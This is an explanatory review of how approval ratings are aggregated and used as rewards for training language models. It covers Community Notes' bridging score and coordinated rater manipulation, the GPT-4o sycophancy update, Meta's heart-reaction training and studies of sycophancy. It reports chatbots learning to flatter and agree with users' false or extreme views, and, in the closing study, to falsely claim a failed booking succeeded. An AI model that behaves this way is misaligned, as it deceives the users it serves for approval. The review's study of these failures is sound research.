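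Voters can also exaggerate. Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views honestly and leave strategic voting to later work. *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that a voter who expects the worst outcome can efficiently compute a false ranking that improves that outcome for them. Limiting each coalition to its proportional share of blocking power reduces the damage from dishonest voting, but it also restricts honest coalitions.

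Asking objectors for a reason is more useful than adjusting the formula. If ten pharmacists among a thousand readers report a dangerous dose, the reply should lose its reward because the dose is wrong, whether or not pharmacists count as a minority. If a large, united group objects to a true statement about vaccines, the statement is still true. The developer can use low approval within a group to choose which replies to review before labeling them. When the objection is about values or respect rather than facts, a welfare function is a reasonable way to include it in the reward.

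### Why the lowest share is usually too low

The smallest of several uncertain numbers tends to be one that chance has pushed down. Suppose every group truly approves of a reply at a rate of 90%, and 12 people vote in each group, as in B's minority. The lowest observed share then averages:

| Number of groups | Average lowest share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.72 |

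No group objects more than the others, but the lowest approval rate tends to fall as the developer checks more groups. With 120 voters in each of ten groups, the lowest rate would average about 0.86. A reward based on the minimum therefore penalizes replies for having small groups among their voters. Using each group's Wilson lower bound would increase this penalty, since the bound for 11 approvals and 1 disapproval is 0.65.

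Lum and colleagues found the same problem in measures of whether a model works equally well for different groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. The measured gap between the best and worst groups was too large on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Leaving out small groups reduces the error, but it excludes the people the measure is supposed to protect.

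They correct a different measure, the variance between groups, by subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance.

The corrected variance can set how many imaginary votes to use when smoothing each group's share toward the reply's overall share, though it doesn't give the lowest group's share. If the overall share is 0.9, the number of imaginary votes is 35 when the true standard deviation between groups is 0.05 and 1.25 when it is 0.2.

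Smoothing can hide the objections of very small groups. If three members vote and all disapprove, adding 35 imaginary votes at 90% approval raises the group's approval share from 0 to 0.83, while adding 1.25 raises it to 0.26. Adding 35 nearly erases the objection, even though three disapprovals would occur only one time in a thousand if the group's true approval rate were 90%. Collecting more votes from small groups, even if that means collecting fewer from large ones, reduces both the noise and the need for smoothing.

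## Scoring agreement across opposing groups

Community Notes, a program on the social network X (formerly Twitter), infers opposing groups from people's ratings, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and these ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. To help decide which notes to show the public, X gives each note a bridging score, which rises when people who usually disagree both approve of the note.

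### The rating model

The score comes from a model that predicts the rating user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is an overall constant that reflects how favorably people rate notes in general.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on the rater's viewpoint. This is the bridging score.
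- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

X fits all these numbers at once so that the predictions come close to the actual ratings. Raters who judge the same notes similarly end up with similar factors, and the resulting axis largely matches political ideology, even though nobody labels the raters as left or right.

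Suppose raters fall into two camps, with a rater factor of +1 for everyone in camp 1 and −1 for everyone in camp 2. For simplicity, let the constant be 0.5 and all rater intercepts 0. The model then predicts 0.5 + i_n + f_n for camp 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n for camp 2.

If camp 1 approves of a note and camp 2 disapproves, a prediction of 0.5 for everyone is too low for camp 1 and too high for camp 2. Raising the note intercept reduces one camp's error but increases the other's. Raising the note factor to 0.5 moves the two predictions in opposite directions, to 1 and 0, and fits both camps exactly. If both camps had approved, the factor would not have helped, and the intercept would have risen to 0.5 instead.

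In this example, the best fit is

note intercept = average of the two camps' approval shares − 0.5,

note factor = (camp 1's share − camp 2's share) / 2.

With the majority as camp 1 and the minority as camp 2, three of the example replies get these values:

| Reply | Camp 1 share | Camp 2 share | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| C, groups mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
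| C, groups opposed | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

B and D both have 90% approval overall, but B's score is about five times D's. C scores 0 in both cases, and only its factor shows whether the split is between the camps.

Here the score ranks replies by the unweighted average of the two groups' shares, regardless of the groups' sizes. That depends on the groups' factors being equally far from zero, because the note intercept is the prediction for an average rater with a factor of 0. The fit may put a large majority closer to zero than a small minority. If the majority's factor were 0.3 and the minority's −1, D's intercept would be 0.31 instead of 0.08, and its factor would be 0.64.

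### What the penalties do

The fit also adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor, which pulls both toward zero.

The difference between the two penalties matters most when only one side has voted. Suppose only members of camp 1 rated a note, and they all approved. The intercept and factor must then add up to about 0.5, but any division between them fits the ratings equally well. The penalty is lowest when the factor is five times the intercept, so the factor is 0.42 and the intercept is 0.08. D has the same values, so a note approved by one side alone is scored much as if most of the other side had objected.

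The penalty on a note stays the same however many ratings it gets, while the errors add up with each rating. Notes with few ratings therefore stay closer to zero, much as a prior holds back a smoothed share. If n approvals come equally from both camps,

note intercept = 0.5 × n / (n + 0.15).

This effect is weak, since two approvals already give 0.47. Averaging the errors over all ratings and the penalties over all notes would make it much stronger. With 91 ratings per note, the penalty weight of 0.15 would act like 13.7, and ten approvals would give only 0.21.

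Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, add up the errors and describe this as X's method. But Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found signs of a stronger effect. When they ran the scoring algorithm on only about eight ratings per note, human-written notes scored an average of 0.18, compared with 0.24 in the full data. The smaller sample also contained different notes and raters, which may explain part of the gap.

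### From score to publication

In the basic version of the rule, X marks a note Helpful and shows it under the post if its intercept is at least 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. Notes with an intercept below −0.05 are marked Not Helpful, and all others stay at Needs More Ratings. In the two-camp example, B would just qualify as Helpful. D would not because of its intercept, and C, which has opposed groups, would not because of both its intercept and its factor.

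The deployed system has further conditions. A note effectively needs about 10 ratings to become Helpful and 5 to become Not Helpful, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. (This is Brad Miller of X, not the Miller who recommended Wilson's lower bound.) Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to X's documentation, describes two more:

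- A note becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side of the axis have rated it, the average rating is 0.4 or less on each side, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.
- A note needs a higher score if raters mark it "incorrect" surprisingly often, given how unlikely the model thought them to do so. If the signal is strong enough, the note can't become Helpful at all.

X also runs several versions of the model on different subsets of the data, such as particular topics or regions, and reconciles their results. It filters out some raters and requires helpful ratings to outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin.

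X had published only 10.85% of the notes in the data that Andreou and Sirivianos studied. The share was 27% for notes about scams and fraud and under 7% for notes about immigration. Only 7.8% of notes in Greek script were published, but they had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised their share to 11.7%, so the main obstacle was a shortage of raters.

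### A second line of disagreement

People who share a political position can still disagree about whether to trust public health agencies or mainstream news. X's model has only one axis, so it can't represent both divisions separately. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two factors for each rater and note, using 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters.

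They read the first axis as left against right. On the second, notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 were furthest from the center and notes about immigration and cryptocurrency closest, so they read it as trust in institutions. To test whether it was real, they hid 2% of the ratings in a later release of the data and predicted them:

| Number of axes | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
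| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second axis improved the predictions about a quarter as much as the first, and a third added almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, a second axis still accounted for half the variation in the note factors but no longer improved the predictions.

A second test used raters' positions learned from eight topics to predict their ratings of notes on two others, COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second axis improved these predictions too, so it reflects something about the raters and not just the subject of a note. It is less certain that the axis reflects trust in institutions, because the axis found in this test matched the institutional one only loosely, and leniency or regional differences could explain part of it.

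Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at the 20% of notes that divided raters least along the political axis, counting only notes with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the center of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Without the 100-rating minimum, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%, but notes far from the center also get fewer ratings, which exaggerates that gap.

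The unpublished notes had lower intercepts whether the model used one axis or two, so adding an axis while keeping the publication rule would not have got them published. These figures therefore don't show that X wrongly rejected good notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some may simply be less helpful. But the one-axis model records these notes as mildly unpopular with everyone, which loses the information that people at one end of the second axis support them.

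A designer who adds the second axis could require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient. The raters who define the axes are unrepresentative in one respect, since the most active tenth cast 61.5% of the ratings.

### Manipulation

People who want to bury a note can rate it Not Helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how many raters it would take to bury one by running X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. The simulation let them set each note's true helpfulness, which real ratings don't reveal. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

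Even in a simulation with honest raters and no political camps, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the notes it should have published. Most of these errors must have been small, because the notes it published were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones it should have published. In a separate simulation where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3%. A lack of ratings may therefore cause much of the problem, although the simulations also differed in other ways.

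Dishonest raters did more damage. When about 12% of raters voted against every note they found helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. A coordinated group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by political side, a group of as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

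X's main defense is a filter that removes raters whose judgments match the final outcomes less than two-thirds of the time. It worked when there were few dishonest raters, but once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their judgments matched those outcomes and the filter no longer removed them.

Attackers don't need 12 percent of a million raters, because they can concentrate on one note while it has few ratings. For example, Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful after it had reached Helpful status. About a day later, the note was back at Needs More Ratings. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another.

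The simulation probably understates some of X's defenses, because it applied the basic publication rule and the deployed system has extra checks. But its simulated raters differ along only one axis, as the algorithm assumes, which should make the algorithm's task easier than it is in reality. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes estimating each rater's quality within the model, to resist manipulation and to reach decisions with fewer ratings.

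### Pressure toward the majority

Judging raters by their agreement with the outcome may also discourage honest dissent. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' final status. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and political alignment with the note fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

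Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which minority raters vote as they expect the majority to vote. The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Twitter changed owners in October 2022, within weeks of the cutoff, and no comparable group of raters was exempt from the new rule. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean people had become fairer to notes from the other side, which the program is meant to encourage.

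X explains in *Contributor scores*, a page of the Community Notes documentation, that it gives more weight to raters who are good at identifying notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful, partly to defend against manipulation. A rating affects the rater's record only if it came before the note received a status. People therefore can't improve their record by copying a published result, but they can still try to guess it.

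Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight raters by how predictable they are after the model has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint. A rater who often disagrees with the majority would keep her influence if she did so consistently. In their tests, this predicted unseen ratings better than X's method. But saboteurs may also be consistent, so the rule could protect them along with honest dissenters. Truong and colleagues found that the filter Alimohammadi and colleagues criticize was useful against small numbers of dishonest raters.

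### The bridging score as a reward

A developer could use the note intercept as the reward for a policy. Compared with the approval share, it would make D much less attractive and leave B near the top. However, the intercept alone allows one camp's enthusiasm to make up for the other's dislike. Approval shares of 1.0 and 0.6 give an intercept of 0.3, and so do shares of 0.8 and 0.8. X limits this with its separate condition on the factor, which a developer could build into the reward:

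reward = note intercept − k × |note factor|.

At k = 0, this is the bridging score. At k = 1, in the two-camp example, it equals the lowest group share minus 0.5. Values in between let approval in one camp partly offset disapproval in the other, so k works similarly to α in the welfare functions.

The model can estimate who usually disagrees with whom only if people rate many of the same items. Community Notes has such data. A chatbot's users mostly rate replies in their own private conversations, so hardly any two of them rate the same reply. A preference dataset with four annotators per pair has only slightly more overlap.

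Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a method for scoring notes before anyone rates them, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note.
2. For each new note that the policy writes, predict those ratings and calculate the note intercept from them.
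3. Use the intercept as the reward.

In the two-camp example, if the reward model predicts an average rating of 0.9 from camp 1 and 0.7 from camp 2, the note gets a reward of 0.3. Predicting each camp's ratings separately keeps the larger camp from dominating the reward and lets the developer change the formula without retraining the reward model.

The proposal has two main risks, both of which Li and colleagues discuss. First, the policy could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest an additional reward for notes that are new in style or research, though they don't specify how to measure this. Second, the policy could learn to write false notes that people on both sides find convincing. Agreement across camps may not catch these errors, because raters often have no time to check the sources and a capable model can assemble plausible evidence for almost any claim.

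### What developers have trained so far

The deployed system closest to the proposal is CN Grok, a version of X's Grok language model. Miller and colleagues report that X trained it further on Community Notes data about what people had previously found helpful. They don't describe the training method or the reward, so it is unclear whether X calculated intercepts from predicted ratings or did something simpler, such as training the model to imitate successful notes.

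Other systems use ratings without training the writer on a bridging reward:

| System | How it uses ratings |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' proposal | Predicted intercept as the reward for training the writer |
| CN Grok | Additional training on Community Notes data, reward not described |
| X's draft filters | Models trained on past ratings choose or reject finished drafts |
| X's deletion model | Early ratings decide whether to withdraw a note |
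| Collaborative Notes | Ratings and suggestions lead to revised versions of a note |
| Li and Bakker's writer | Ratings evaluate the finished notes |

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the fifth of these. An experienced contributor flags a post, and an AI system drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to write a new version. The feedback changes that note, which is different from changing the model's parameters to improve future notes.

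X's terms also prohibit outside developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation model, even though the ratings are public.

### A field study of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker tested how raters respond to AI notes on X. Their system searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a note was justified, wrote it and checked its quality. From November 2025 to January 2026 it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which X labeled as AI-written. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

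Only 13.1% of the AI notes reached a final status of Helpful, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. But the AI system could write about a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so on posts with both AI and human notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes averaged 110 ratings and the AI notes 60, and notes with fewer ratings get lower scores.

Individual ratings are less affected by this. After adjusting for differences between raters and between notes, Li and Bakker estimated how much higher people rated the AI notes on the scale from 0 to 1:

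| Raters | Advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum. The simple averages support this, but the adjusted advantage among right-leaning raters is close to zero. In the analysis that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the advantage becomes negative for raters with a factor above about 0.55. Raters in the center and on the left therefore liked the AI notes better, and the notes didn't lose much support on the moderate right. This should still raise the note intercept, because an average can rise when only one side's ratings do.

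The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. On these 13,721 ratings, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have become Helpful, which was not a significant difference.

AI notes had the largest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. They were also about a third longer and cited more sources, so the ratings can't show whether people preferred them because they were more accurate or because they looked more thorough.

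### X's own note writer

X runs a much larger system, the Community Writer, which uses CN Grok and the general model Grok 4.20. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. The number of Helpful notes from all writers grew by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers in September 2025.

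Much of this success comes from selection. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a Helpful note. Each of the two writers then produces up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the best one from each. Several more models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. In the largest feed of posts, four weeks of filtering went like this:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
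| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first filter | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a Helpful note | 946 |

After the system submits a note, the deletion model checks the note's ratings every minute. It counts helpful and unhelpful ratings separately for raters on each side of the axis and in the middle, and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. Of the ratings given to the system's notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by the most successful human writers.

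Miller and colleagues compare the whole system with other writers but not CN Grok with Grok 4.20, so we can't tell how much CN Grok's training contributed. X may have the data for a fair comparison, because its system submitted notes from both models on a random 10% of posts where both had passed the filters. All six authors work on Community Notes at the company that owns X, although the software is open source and outside raters decide each note's status.

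X rewards the developers of AI writers too, through a daily limit on notes. It depends mainly on

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes.

The hit rate is a net score divided by the number of notes, with each note's status counted as a vote. A developer whose hit rate rises from 10% to 20% can submit 500 notes a day instead of 50. By a similar measure, human writers average about 1.4%. This daily limit gives developers a strong reason to improve their writers, but also to avoid posts that people are unlikely to agree on.

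X's system already skips some posts that deserve a note. The largest feed contained 73% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful, but the first filter reduced this to 56%. Human writers cover part of the gap for now, as 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI note.

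## What models learn when approval becomes the reward

A forum that sorts by votes only reorders replies that people have already written. If its formula overrates flattery, flattering replies move up the page, but their number stays the same. Training a policy changes what gets written, because each update makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of replies that score highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to the usual training objective, in which β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

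starting probability × e^(reward/β).

Unlike a ranked page, a trained policy depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and flattery adds 1 to the reward. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7, which raises the share of flattering replies to 23%. With β = 0.2, it multiplies the odds by 148, and the share rises to 94%.

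### One vote per reply

In a chat product, usually only one person sees a given reply, so it gets one vote or none. Replies like C and D, with a thousand votes each, don't occur. A reply with one vote has an approval share of 0 or 1 and a Wilson lower bound of 0 or 0.21.

The reward model does the averaging instead, by predicting the probability that the user will approve. If 100 people ask nearly the same question, get nearly the same reply, and 90 approve, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.9. The model has then recovered B's approval share from 100 separate conversations.

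There is some evidence that training a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair works. For *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the chat characters in Meta's apps, Nie, Guan and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of replies. A reward model trained on one random label per pair picked the right reply in 71.0% of unanimous test pairs, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8% for one without this training.

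Votes on separate replies also work nearly as well as comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public set of preference pairs, deleted one reply from each and labeled the other as approved or disapproved. Their reward model was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from real users would probably produce a less accurate model, because these labels came from annotators who had seen both replies.

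The reward model's input also includes the conversation before the reply, which can reveal who is voting. Suppose one camp likes a reply and another dislikes it. If users' messages show which camp they belong to, the model can predict 95% approval for a user in the first camp and 5% for a user in the second, instead of averaging the two. The policy then gets the highest reward by agreeing with whoever is asking.

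### KTO and the price of a disapproval

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a policy directly on unpaired approvals and disapprovals. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people perceive gains and losses inspired it. Like DPO, it uses the policy's implied reward for each reply instead of a separate reward model.

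KTO compares this implied reward with a reference point, β times an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. Let x be the difference, and σ the logistic function. Training tries to increase the total value of the votes:

- each approval is worth w₊ × σ(x)
- each disapproval is worth w₋ × σ(−x)

The developer sets the two weights. (The paper calls them λ_D and λ_U, for "desirable" and "undesirable".) Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), a reply with U approvals and D disapprovals has a total value of

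w₋D + (w₊U − w₋D) × σ(x).

Raising the reply's probability increases this total only if w₊U exceeds w₋D, so KTO acts on a weighted net score in which one disapproval cancels w₋/w₊ approvals.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the approvals 1 to 1.5 times that of the disapprovals. If the data contain ten disapprovals for every approval, each approval should count 10 to 15 times as much as a disapproval. If nine votes in ten are approvals, one disapproval should cancel six to nine of them. The table shows how this changes the push on the five replies:

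| Reply | U/D | Equal weights: U − D | Disapprovals count nine times: U − 9D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 90/10 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 500/500 | 0 | −4,000 |
| D | 900/100 | 800 | 0 |
| E | 1/1 | 0 | −8 |

When the two totals are equal, a reply breaks even if its approval share matches the average in the data, here 90%. A setting that appears to correct for unbalanced data therefore also determines how much each disapproval counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving disapprovals more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

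For a reply with 60% approval, a reward model that predicts approval has a finite target, 0.6, while KTO with equal weights keeps pushing the reply up, though more and more weakly as σ(x) levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that at equal weights their method settles contradictory feedback in the majority's favor, which conflicts with theories of fairness that put the worst off first. Because σ(x) levels off, votes on replies with extreme implied rewards also have little effect. This protects against mislabeled examples, but it could also keep objections from changing a reply that the policy already strongly favors.

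In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, one model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Halving the weight on approvals lowered the KTO score to 47.0%, and doubling it lowered the score to 43.0%. But the researchers made their approvals and disapprovals by splitting up preference pairs, so the experiments don't show what happens with ratings from real users.

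### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started restoring the previous version four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

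A small change in the weight on the thumbs reward can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.5 for a flattering reply and the thumbs reward adds 1 before weighting. The net reward for flattery is then −0.1 at a weight of 0.4 and +0.1 at a weight of 0.6.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. The results were good, but a trial that counts thumbs ratings is unlikely to catch a fault caused by rewarding them. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI went ahead.

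The episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gives no comparison with a version trained without that reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How training amplifies agreement

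Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain when this kind of drift occurs. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Training increases sycophancy if, among the replies the starting model would write, the average of e^(reward/β) is higher for those that agree with the false belief than for those that correct it, and reduces sycophancy if that average is lower.

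With a large β, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. With a small β, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time. Its corrections always score 1, while its agreeing replies score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. With β = 5, training lowers agreement from 50% to 47%. With β = 0.5, it raises agreement to 85%. A developer who checks only the averages would miss this increase, which happens because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing replies that score 3.

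Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's error above correcting it. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an unjustified challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The replies that accepted the error had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

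The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The instructions to agree or correct may have produced unusual replies, but the measured gaps still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

In the theory, such gaps come from annotators who prefer agreeable replies. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, since someone who holds a false belief may rate a correction poorly. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in chat products are a particularly risky source of reward, because the voter is nearly always the person who asked.

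Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = β × log(average of e^(reward/β) for agreeing replies / the same average for correcting replies),

or 0 if this is negative. In the example with β = 0.5, λ is 0.86, and agreement stays at its original 50%. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

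Another approach removes human approval from the reward. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question several times and predict how its other answers would split. Answers that are more common than predicted get a higher reward. If 60% of the answers are "true" and the typical prediction was 50%, "true" gets log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and "false" gets log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

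Training on this reward made the model change its answer under pressure less often (4% of the time, down from 23%) and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The method needs no correct answers, but it rewards a model for its own beliefs, which may be wrong. It also doesn't help decide what to do when people want different things.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a model to earn heart emojis from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because these reactions predicted whether users would come back. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a new user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase for thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds.

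Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers collected a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies had hearts. Every other reply counted as a 0, whether the user had disliked it or not reacted. The prediction is therefore closer to approvals per reader than to an approval share.

They checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then trained three policies on a combination of rewards, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for love. In a live test, each policy answered at least a million prompts:

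| Weight on love | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The drop of 0.25 in the last row is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means annotators would prefer the better reply about 56% of the time.

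The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The policy also learned to end conversations. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave a heart when they finish chatting. With the highest love weight, the model sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row to a user who was still typing. Both love-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

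The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million replies. The same policy wrote "bye" in about 20,000 more replies per million. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones and tended to penalize justified refusals. Han and colleagues kept the weight on the love reward low to limit the side effects, and suggest counting that reward only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

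### Why CharacterFlywheel uses thumbs only for ranking

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward comes from annotators' comparisons. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs up, and these largely agreed with the main reward about which versions of the chatbot were better. They still judged the thumbs predictions unfit as a direct reward, because of four biases:

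- Users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The predictions therefore favor long answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions favor flattery.
- The ratio of approvals to disapprovals varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict votes well by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
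- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two biases match the missing questions and repeated goodbyes in the love experiment. The other two show why accuracy on past votes can be misleading. Replies that a policy writes to the same prompt share the same use and earlier conversation, so a model that relies on those can't identify the best reply.

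The researchers grew more cautious after version 12 of the chatbot failed. The reward model's preference for the new version over the old one rose to 70.7% on prompts from users but fell to 43.7% on internal prompts, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Thumbs were not version 12's main reward, so its failure is a warning against optimizing any learned reward too hard. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%.

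Thumbs predictions still help rank candidate replies. For each prompt, existing models write several replies, a reward model picks the best, and that reply joins the training data if its score is high enough. The ranking also uses two extra scores, the predicted probability of a thumbs up and the predicted probability that the user continues the conversation.

Ranking can only select from what current models already write, which limits how far the policy can move in one round but doesn't remove the biases. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidates at each step, and repeated selection still produced the goodbyes when the love reward had a high weight. The method's safety therefore depends on how much weight the developer gives the thumbs and how often they repeat the selection.

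*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer can then see which behavior the policy is exploiting and penalize it.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users approve of replies that harm them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

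In one setting, a booking tool failed and users disapproved when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, the chatbot inferred the user's political views from the question and learned to agree with them, however extreme they were.

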